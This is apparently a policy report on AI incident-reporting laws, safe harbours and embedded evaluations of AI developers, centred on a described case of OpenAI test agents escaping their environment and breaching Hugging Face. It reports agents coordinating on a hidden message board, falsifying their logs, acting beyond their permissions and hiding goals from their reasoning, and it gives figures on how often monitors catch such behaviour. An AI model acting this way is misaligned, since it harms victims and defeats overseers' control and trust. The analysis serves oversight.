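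Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm. Airlines must report certain accidents, and hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies. Such duties can change behaviour. When US states required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. The wording of the duty also matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

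People usually report near misses through voluntary systems. By one estimate from medicine, near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so a system that excludes them loses most of the available warnings, but including them can overwhelm the people who read the reports. Wei and Heim find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

Who receives reports tends to depend on the reporting system's purpose. Regulators run most mandatory systems because they can enforce the duty to report, while bodies without regulatory powers are better able to collect admissions of error. A regulator may also not want to ask for reports that make its own work look bad. Anonymity is most useful to individuals who fear retaliation. Companies that must report usually do so under their own names, though the recipient may keep those names confidential.

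These findings describe what other industries do. Wei and Heim did not calculate whether the benefits of incident reporting exceed its costs, and they acknowledge that other measures might achieve the same goals better.

### What confidential reporting could have caught at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach itself would probably fall outside the protection of an ASRS for AI, because it harmed another company and may have involved a crime. Under aviation's rules, NASA would have passed such a report to the authorities with the names attached.

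The earlier warnings fit the reporting model much better. OpenAI staff saw some of the agents' misuse of Artifactory in May, and in late June on-call staff let a test run continue despite it. An uneasy engineer could have reported this to an outside body, where an analyst might have recognised the danger, particularly if staff at another developer had reported something similar.

The report would still have depended on someone noticing the behaviour. Pilots usually know when they have descended too early, but OpenAI took at least a month to notice the Australian portal breach. Aviation's ten-day limit can start when the pilot learns of the violation, or when the pilot should have known about it. An AI version would need a similar test, because otherwise a developer could keep its protection by not looking at its logs.

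### Anonymity among a handful of developers

NASA can hide one pilot among the thousands who report each month. If only five developers took part in an AI reporting system, removing a company's name from its report would protect its identity much less. Each of the other four would know it hadn't filed the report, leaving only four candidates. A mention of the type of test, the number of agents or the software the agents exploited could easily identify the company.

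Deleting those details would protect the company but remove much of the lesson. Aviation had a milder version of this problem. Until 1995 the ASRS database omitted the make and model of the aircraft, so readers could not tell whether a reported fault affected their own type. A warning about an AI system may be similarly hard to use if it omits the model and the surrounding software.

The recipient could publish pooled summaries, waiting until, say, three developers had reported similar events and then describing what the cases had in common. This would work for recurring problems, such as agents that falsify logs, but it would delay warnings about new ones. Before Flight 514 crashed, only one crew was known to have made the same mistake and survived, so a rule requiring three similar reports would have held back the warning that TWA's pilots needed.

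Urgent hazards therefore need a different approach. The recipient could immediately tell every developer what to check without naming the source, and accept that some would guess who reported the hazard. A correct guess might embarrass the company but need not lead to a fine, because the law can bar a regulator from using a report as evidence even when everyone knows who filed it.

Collecting reports from more companies would also help. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reports from across the supply chain, including businesses that deploy models. They point out that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what happens to it after release. A report's source would be harder to identify among hundreds of companies than among five, and some of those companies would see incidents that the developer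 never could. However, they would know little about incidents during a developer's own training and testing.

### Companies and their employees as reporters

Pilots have a personal incentive to report to ASRS because a report can save their licence, but the terms fit companies poorly. It is often unclear whether a company's violation was inadvertent, because one team may have known about a risk that another did not. The requirement of five years without a violation would also exclude a large developer soon after its first offence, when its reports might be most useful.

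Companies also have stronger reasons to stay silent. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to share technical information with competitors, and that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. GovAI recommends trial schemes for safe harbours, which might reduce that fear, but a regulator's promise would not stop a customer from suing.

Individual employees could report instead, as pilots do. They would not need their employer's permission, and several people could describe the same event from different positions. Most AI engineers have no government licence at stake, but they could lose their jobs, and an employer may claim that the report broke a confidentiality agreement. The aviation waiver does not address these risks because it binds only the FAA, so a reporting system for AI would also need to protect employees from their employers. Even then, the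 details of a report could reveal who wrote it if only six people saw the incident. The recipient could reduce this risk by asking the company for all its records of a certain kind, so that the request did not point to one event.

Some airlines run their own reporting programmes with the FAA and the pilots' union. AI companies have almost no unions, so engineers have no comparable organisation to defend them or negotiate a programme's terms. An earlier paper on the aviation system, NASA's *ASRS*, warns that companies with internal programmes may suppress information that embarrasses them or puts them at a competitive disadvantage. If companies do not share what they know, others cannot learn from it, as happened with United's warning in 1974.

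### Reports that could help an attacker

NASA can publish most of what it learns because a description of a confusing runway sign is of little use to a criminal. A detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment, however, could show an attacker or another agent how to get out of a similar one. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which people need to share to learn from them, from security weaknesses, which are risky to share.

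The software industry handles such weaknesses by telling the supplier first and publishing later, as OpenAI did with the Artifactory flaw. This works when the supplier can fix the problem. But a model's tendency to look for a way out may be much harder to remove than a flaw in the software it used, so waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing. Whoever receives the reports could send the technical details only to those who run similar systems and publish a general description. The recipient would need good security, because a collection of unfixed weaknesses would attract thieves.

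A recipient of AI reports would also need analysts who understand them. NASA requires its analysts to have at least ten years of experience in aviation and can recruit from a large supply of retired pilots and controllers. Frontier AI is too new to have many retired experts, and most people with recent experience have worked for one of the companies concerned or may hope to. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest and note that there are no agreed standards yet for analysing AI incidents. But because there are few developers, the recipient might be able to investigate every serious report instead of processing a fifth of them.

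NASA's case for confidential reporting depends on being able to ask the people involved why something happened. An engineer could explain why she let a test continue, but only the AI agents took part in what followed, and their explanations are less dependable. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise the problem.

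## Incident reporting rules for AI developers

Unlike pilots, who can choose whether to report a mistake to NASA, AI developers must report some incidents under laws in California and the European Union. New York will also require reports from 1 January 2027. The laws differ most in what they count as an incident. OpenAI notified the European Commission that its agents had breached Hugging Face, but California officials concluded that the breach did not meet the state's threshold.

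### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
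- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

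The developer must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a danger before any incident occurs, although the developers write them.

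New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident than California's. Its 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of a developer's controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the definition close to California's. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, and developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

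The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

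A separate, voluntary Code of Practice lets developers show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the Code, a developer must report an incident within a set number of days of becoming aware that its model was involved: two for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

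| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Close to California's definition | Death or other serious harm; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
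| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass reports to other parts of government | Similar to California's | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Publication | Annual anonymised summary from 2027 | Annual report by the new office | No duty to publish incident reports |
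| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. California's penalty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold, although smaller ones have the same duty to report.

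California's office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal one is at least as strict. The federal measures described below therefore matter somewhat in California too, but the office would struggle to treat voluntary guidance as equivalent to a legal duty.

### Why the breach counted in the EU but not in California

Three of California's four definitions clearly exclude the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. An agent could copy every private file a company owns without meeting any of these three definitions.

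The definition that covers deception is a closer fit. The agents communicated through a hidden message board, and some falsified entries in their own logs. California's law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. However, the test measured whether they could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The lawyer would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They could cite the joint attack by about 700 agents on an outside company, but OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and had no plan to cause mass harm. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, though less obvious than the absence of casualties makes it seem.

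The case for reporting the breach would have been stronger under New York's original bill, because the agents acted without a user's request and OpenAI's controls failed. The amended law will probably treat a similar breach as California's does. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident.

In the EU, the incident fits most clearly under the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its deadline to report under the Code was 25 July. Commission officials say they heard about the incident before it became public on 21 July, which would put the notice well within the deadline.

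The AI Act alone would have left more room for dispute. It is unclear whether taking internal data and four private code repositories amounts to serious harm to property. If Meta's agents had carried out the same attack, Meta could have argued that they had not caused a serious incident, since it never accepted the Code's broader list. It is also unclear whether the Act's duties cover one of OpenAI's two models, a prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, because those duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market.

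None of these laws would have required a report about the warnings in May and June. The Code calls for data on near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident that the developer is already reporting. In July, that data could have helped officials understand how the breach developed, but it would have come too late to help prevent it.

### Federal guidance on control incidents

The definition of a control incident in the October 2026 key practices from three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, fits the breach much better, although compliance is voluntary. An agent must take significant uninstructed actions, but these don't have to cause injury or financial damage, and they can happen in training and testing as well as in ordinary use.

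Under this definition, OpenAI had a control incident no later than 26 May, by which time some agents had used its package store to reach the internet. The failed attempt on 8 May was at least a near miss, for which the agencies' test is a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. Some events are both, such as the Hugging Face breach. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes a payment, operates machinery or contacts an outsider without authorisation. Anthropic's false murder tip therefore counts as a control incident, even though the model sent it without using a stolen password.

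The agencies' exclusion of actions directed by an attacker also covers a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted. The exclusion separates two problems that need different solutions. If an agent followed an attacker's orders, the developer has to make it harder to deceive, but if it left its test environment without such orders, the developer has to find out what in its training or task led it to do so.

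A developer may not know which of these happened until it has finished investigating. Suppose an agent visits a hundred websites and then uses a stolen password. Staff would have to check all of them for hidden instructions before they could rule out an attacker. If they waited for the answer before telling anyone, the exclusion would delay the report. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. He sells protection against such attacks, but his objection is reasonable from a victim's point of view, because a company whose files have been stolen needs a warning regardless of who instructed the agent.

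It is also unclear whether another agent counts as an "adversarial source". Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had read other agents' posts on the message board. If those other agents count, a developer could claim that most of its agents were following instructions and only a few had misbehaved. It makes more sense to treat the whole group as the source, which the definition allows because it refers to actions by "one or more" agents.

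#### Telling victims, government and the public

The last three of the ten practices deal with reporting. According to a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review, a developer should first notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems were only a route to another target. In July, this would have included the owners of the four accounts that OpenAI's agents entered on other services. The developer should also give the victims' security teams timelines and transcripts. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from its own 17,000 recorded events, so OpenAI's transcripts could have saved its staff a lot of work.

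A developer should first make any reports to the government that the law requires, then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to CAISSI, the testing centre within NIST, and to a new AI security centre at the NSA. The voluntary report should list the systems the agent entered, describe what it did without permission and explain why it did so. NIST cannot fine anyone, so in this respect it resembles NASA more than the FAA. Because the NSA is an intelligence agency, some companies with foreign customers may be less comfortable reporting to it.

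Developers should also tell the public where appropriate and as early as feasible, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. Both conditions leave the decision largely to the developer, so OpenAI could have used them to justify either its quick announcement in July or its weeks of silence about the German wiki.

Several other practices would make reports more reliable. Developers should keep logs that agents cannot alter, the model's weights, and a record of any actions the system blocked. People should verify the main facts, and investigators should cross-check them with a model from a different family. This cross-check addresses a problem METR and Redwood's investigators faced when they had to use one of the models involved in the attack to read many of the July transcripts. The agencies also want developers to open channels for victims to report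 an agent's behaviour to them. The moderator of the German wiki could have used such a channel if he had suspected that the spam came from OpenAI.

The practices could acquire legal force without a new statute. A National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. It also notes that the agencies do not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. The article advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate to preserve that protection. This is sensible for a client, but it could also keep the most candid account of a failure from everyone else.

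MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will revise its general guide to incident response and may add a part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways. NIST also plans to examine what technical evidence organisations should record and share. This work may eventually make reports from different companies easier to compare, but NIST cannot require companies to submit them.

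### The White House task force

Hoefer reports that in October President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who advise him on AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer also notes that the statement came after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed real visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated".

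They did not specify a penalty. The task force also held its first official meeting that month without discussing any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. Existing laws may apply to some incidents, and a regulator can punish a company for breaking them, but a press statement does not create a general duty to report. The statement also does not specify whether "immediately" means within an hour of an alert or after confirming what happened, or whether an agent's failed attempt to escape counts as an incident.

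Emil Michael, a senior technology official at the Pentagon and a vice chair of the task force, is designing the process that should answer these questions. It is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

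#### The November proposal on liability

The task force met again on 12 November and discussed reducing the legal consequences of cybersecurity incidents. News reports disagree about who would benefit.

A Reuters report carried by CNA describes options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to reveal attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. It treats Michael's work on reporting standards for AI developers separately. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays in Arabic a Bloomberg account of liability relief meant to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official cited in that account said the task force urged agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve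 liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes a request that regulators not take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

Under Reuters' and Geller's versions, relief would go to organisations that suffer an attack, as Hugging Face did. If Bloomberg's version covers incidents that a developer's own agents cause, it could also protect OpenAI. Officials justified the relief by saying that security measures which were adequate until recently may no longer be enough. That reason applies much better to a victim than to the company whose agents attacked it. The accounts may overlap, since an AI company can itself be the victim of a cyberattack. Until the administration publishes the terms, it would be premature to say that it has offered developers a safe harbour for their agents' behaviour.

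Even under the broadest version, a customer or a state attorney general could still sue, because the task force's recommendation to hold back would apply only to federal agencies. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) notes that the government did not explain how the relief would relate to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about digital threats. That law expires in December 2026, and if Congress does not renew it, companies could lose its protection while waiting for new protection.

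#### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general AI incident reporting law. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have directed NIST to add AI weaknesses to its national database of software vulnerabilities, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. A Senate bill now under consideration would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill would cover some frontier developers, but a company could avoid the requirement by not selling to the Pentagon.

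### Sharing among developers

A developer can also warn its competitors directly. Under the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement, members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information on serious risks to national security and public safety. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists three categories:

- flaws that could compromise the safety or security of an AI system
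- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in the company's package store fits the first category, and their ability to coordinate a long attack could fit the last. The agreement has no separate category for a model that breaks its operator's limits, so a developer might not share an incident if the software flaw was trivial and the model's abilities were already well known. For example, the agent that filed real visa applications needed no remarkable skill to find a public form, but other companies could still learn from the mistake in the test's design.

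This channel has a clear advantage over a report to a government office because the people who receive the warning run similar systems and can check them the same day. But the public cannot judge how well the exchange works. The Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear, and no public record shows whether OpenAI warned other members in May that its agents were leaving messages for one another. The agreement also does little for organisations outside the Forum, such as Hugging Face or the owner of the German wiki.

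### GovAI's seven proposals

In September 2026, GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations for reporting laws. Together they cover the period from before a reportable incident to after the repair.

1. **Require reports of near misses.** This would have covered the agent's failed attempt to get online on 8 May. Such a duty would need a threshold, because NIST and its partners expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and a report on every blocked attempt could overwhelm an authority.
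2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that looked only at products would have missed them.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.** METR and Redwood could examine the July breach only because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI set the period they studied.
4. **Require more reliable attribution of agents.** Victims need a way to find out whose agent has entered their systems. An identifying mark in an agent's web traffic might help, but an agent that wanted to hide could remove it, so developers would also need good records.
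5. **Specify what data developers must keep.** An investigator cannot recover logs that a company deleted before it discovered the incident.
6. **Encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours.**
7. **Require a plan to fix the failure.** Authorities would check that the developer had carried it out, and other companies would receive the lessons.

The proposals depend on one another, so the order in which governments adopt them matters. A near-miss reporting rule would not help other developers without a plan for sharing lessons, and independent investigators would achieve little if the logs had been lost. Data retention should come early because no later law can restore lost data. Retention is also cheaper than an investigation, although storing model weights and long transcripts still costs money and may conflict with a duty to delete personal data.

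Most of the seven items on the list would give developers more duties and give anyone suing them more evidence, which explains why the list includes a safe harbour.

### Safe harbour against accountability

Kolt and colleagues support liability protection for companies that take part in a reporting system, because developers may otherwise withhold anything that increases their legal exposure. This argument is partly right, but opponents can also reasonably reply that a company should not escape responsibility for harming someone just by reporting the incident.

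Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. Hiding it would cost $30 million if outsiders discovered it, and the chance of discovery is 20%. Hiding the incident would then cost $6 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. California's maximum penalty for failing to report would raise that average only to $6.2 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion $600 million, which would raise the average to $126 million.

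A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting. If it reduced that cost to $5 million, the company would save money by coming forward even without a larger fine. Even without a safe harbour, hiding the incident would cost more than reporting it if outside researchers raised the chance of discovery above one in three. The figures are invented, and real companies also care about their reputation and about preventing harm, but the example shows that a safe harbour is only one way to obtain reports. Governments with weak penalties and little ability to detect incidents need one most.

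The drawbacks of a safe harbour depend on what it protects. A narrow one bars anyone from using the report as evidence but lets victims prove the same facts in other ways. A broader one excuses the event itself. Aviation's conditional waiver falls between the two.

A safe harbour that protected only the report would have done little to weaken a legal claim by Hugging Face. It had its own records of the attack, including the address of an OpenAI server, and could have used them in court. Other victims have almost no evidence of their own. A website owner may not know that an agent has copied private files until the developer reports it, and that report is then the only evidence. A safe harbour would encourage disclosure most in these cases, because the developer could otherwise expect to go undetected, but it would also weaken the victim's claim most. One solution is to protect the report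 only if the developer notifies the victim and hands over the relevant logs. The victim could then use the logs in court, but not the engineers' explanation of their own mistakes.

Other conditions could stop companies from abusing the protection. A company would lose its safe harbour if it missed a fixed reporting deadline, knowingly left out important facts, or ignored an earlier warning about the same weakness. The last condition would be hard to apply to OpenAI, where some staff had seen the agents' message board in May but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what it meant. A strict rule would treat the company as having known, which would encourage it to pass warnings to its leaders but could also discourage staff from writing them down.

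Kolt and colleagues also suggest a financial incentive that does not excuse any harm. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. A developer that stayed silent about an incident would then lose money even if nobody could prove that the incident had injured anyone. The authority would still need a way to recognise bad faith, because a developer that finds no incidents may be unusually careful or may not be looking.

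The Trump administration has alternated between threatening AI companies and protecting them. In October it supported using legal liability to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause disputes over who pays. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless, has gained support. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work and could restrict open-source development.

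Strict liability would also change what companies have reason to hide. Victims would not need to prove carelessness, so an engineer's admission that she missed a warning would do less legal damage, and the company could be more open about why an incident happened. But it would have a stronger reason to conceal the incident itself, because proof that its agent caused the harm would be enough to make it pay. A country that adopted strict liability would therefore have a greater need for reliable attribution and for logs that agents cannot alter.

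The body that offers a safe harbour must be able to honour it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead the task force, and his agency took steps towards legal action against AI companies days after they signed the September accord, according to Shorouk News. Developers may hesitate to report incidents to a group that includes an agency that might take legal action against them, much as pilots avoided the FAA's first reporting programme. Sending the reports to NIST would reduce that concern, but only legislation could reliably keep them out of private lawsuits.

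## What independent evaluators can examine and what they have found

Reporting laws depend on a developer noticing a problem and describing it honestly. Independent evaluators can look for problems themselves, but only in what the developer lets them examine. On 26 June 2026, the research organisation METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen days later, agents running on that model and another began breaking into Hugging Face. They had reached the internet through a weakness in OpenAI's package store that a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

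### From the public product to the developer's offices

The shallowest kind of evaluation uses the product that any customer can buy. It can show whether a model answers dangerous requests and how easily users can bypass its safeguards, but not what unreleased models can do or how the developer's staff use them.

The developer may also see the evaluator's questions and train later models on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, avoided this when it tested Google's Gemini. AVERI's questions and the model's weights entered a secure part of Google's computers in encrypted form. Both sides approved the code beforehand, and the hardware could prove that it was running that code. Google could not read the questions, AVERI could not copy the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI then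 gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how Gemini performed.

Before releasing a model, a developer can let evaluators test it through a private connection, while there is still time to delay the release. Sometimes they test a version that does not refuse requests, which shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. But a test of the finished model can miss behaviour that appeared earlier in training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that signs of a model pursuing a hidden goal can increase during training and then disappear, because the model has learned to keep them out of its written reasoning. To notice this, evaluators would need copies of the model saved during training. Even then, they would not know which passwords the developer gives its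 internal agents, or whether anyone reads the alerts those agents set off.

Internal documents can answer some of those questions because they show what a developer knew and whether it had evidence for its public claims. However, a figure in a document can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Records can also be incomplete. The transcripts of that incident were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, partly because some runs had ended early.

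Interviews with staff can fill some gaps, since engineers know about unwritten practices and often know where safeguards are weak. But staff may hold back with a stranger, and they can describe only what they know. In early July, for example, OpenAI's incident-response leaders could honestly have told an interviewer that agents were not coordinating.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR used several of these kinds of access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models, and the companies answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored those models. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Soon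 after METR published this conclusion, the Hugging Face breach made the concern look realistic. But the published conclusion was too general for OpenAI to work out from it which of its systems to repair.

An evaluator who works inside the company can test those systems directly. For example, they can deliberately make an agent misbehave, check whether a monitor detects it, and follow the alert to the person who is supposed to read it. They can also compare the written policy with what staff do.

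### Four levels of assurance

Evaluations with very different access can produce similar-looking reports, so readers need to know how much confidence each report deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors at this level still rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires auditors to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. For example, an AAL-1 auditor might conclude that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. An AAL-2 auditor might also ask who inside the company can use a version without those refusals.

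At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and trials to make them so. Hardware-based proof of which code ran, as in AVERI's test of Gemini, could help. But it covers only one computation, and a company could still hide a second model or a set of records.

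The levels apply to audits of a whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the company's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Deep access to one part of a company is therefore not enough for a high level. An evaluator who spends three weeks inside a company studying one monitoring system may understand that system very well but learn little about the rest of the company.

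Audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

### The case for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues argue that the risks from a model depend on how its developer uses it internally, and that evaluators can best study this from inside. They give five benefits. Evaluators could:

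- see sensitive material on company computers in a controlled room, so the developer would not have to send passwords and data over the internet
- test the systems the developer really uses, which change too often for anyone to keep an accurate copy outside
- follow up a surprising result by walking over to the engineer responsible
- find weaknesses before they cause an incident
- start investigating an incident at once, because they would already have contracts, permissions and knowledge of the systems

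Other industries already have on-site inspectors, which shows that companies can work with them. In the United States, at least two resident inspectors work at each nuclear plant, bank examiners are always present at the largest banks, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector. However, these inspectors have legal powers that AI evaluators lack.

Developers have reason to hesitate before giving evaluators access, because evaluators may overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor. Waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce this risk. Evaluators bound by such waiting periods might in some respects be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

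Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an embedded evaluator's notes. If assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take this risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept it, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. They are right about the purpose of an assessment, but this won't persuade a company that can decline, so it is a better argument for making assessments compulsory than for volunteering.

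### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they begin.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; whether models pursue the goals their developer intended | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Direct use of systems; contact with staff; documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
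| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish agreed tasks; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses; at regular intervals; after certain events; unannounced | Continuous presence, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
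| What becomes public? | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, with government as a later addition |

Monitoring is a good place to start because evaluators can measure how well it works. In METR research cited by Charnock and colleagues, monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average, and 80% when they could also read the agent's written reasoning. This advantage may not last, because OpenAI's newer Astra model is better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat the measurement for each new model.

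#### Continuous access

A visit of fixed length has a predictable cost, but the evaluators may run out of time, and the company's systems will change after they leave. The company can also make its practices look better than usual before a scheduled visit. Nuclear and food inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced, which is harder at an AI company that must first vet visitors and prepare computers for them.

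Visits after an incident or a failed safeguard use evaluators' time well, but they depend on the developer to call evaluators in. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test run continue in late June probably would not have called in an outside team, but an evaluator already on site could have seen the same alert and disagreed with their decision.

Continuous access also has drawbacks. Few organisations can do this work, so a permanent team at one developer leaves fewer people for the others. Evaluators may also become too friendly with the people they work beside. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues from outside the company review the findings from time to time.

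#### Quarterly reports and escalation

Each quarterly report would describe what the evaluators examined, the evidence for their findings and any earlier recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. The developer would publish a reply with a timetable and give reasons for any recommendation it rejected.

A quarterly report would be too slow for an urgent problem. Less than ten weeks passed between the first failed attempt by OpenAI's agents to get online through the package store and the end of the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues therefore want a named senior employee to be responsible for acting on the evaluators' findings. If the response is inadequate or the danger is particularly serious, the evaluators would go to the board or an equivalent body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

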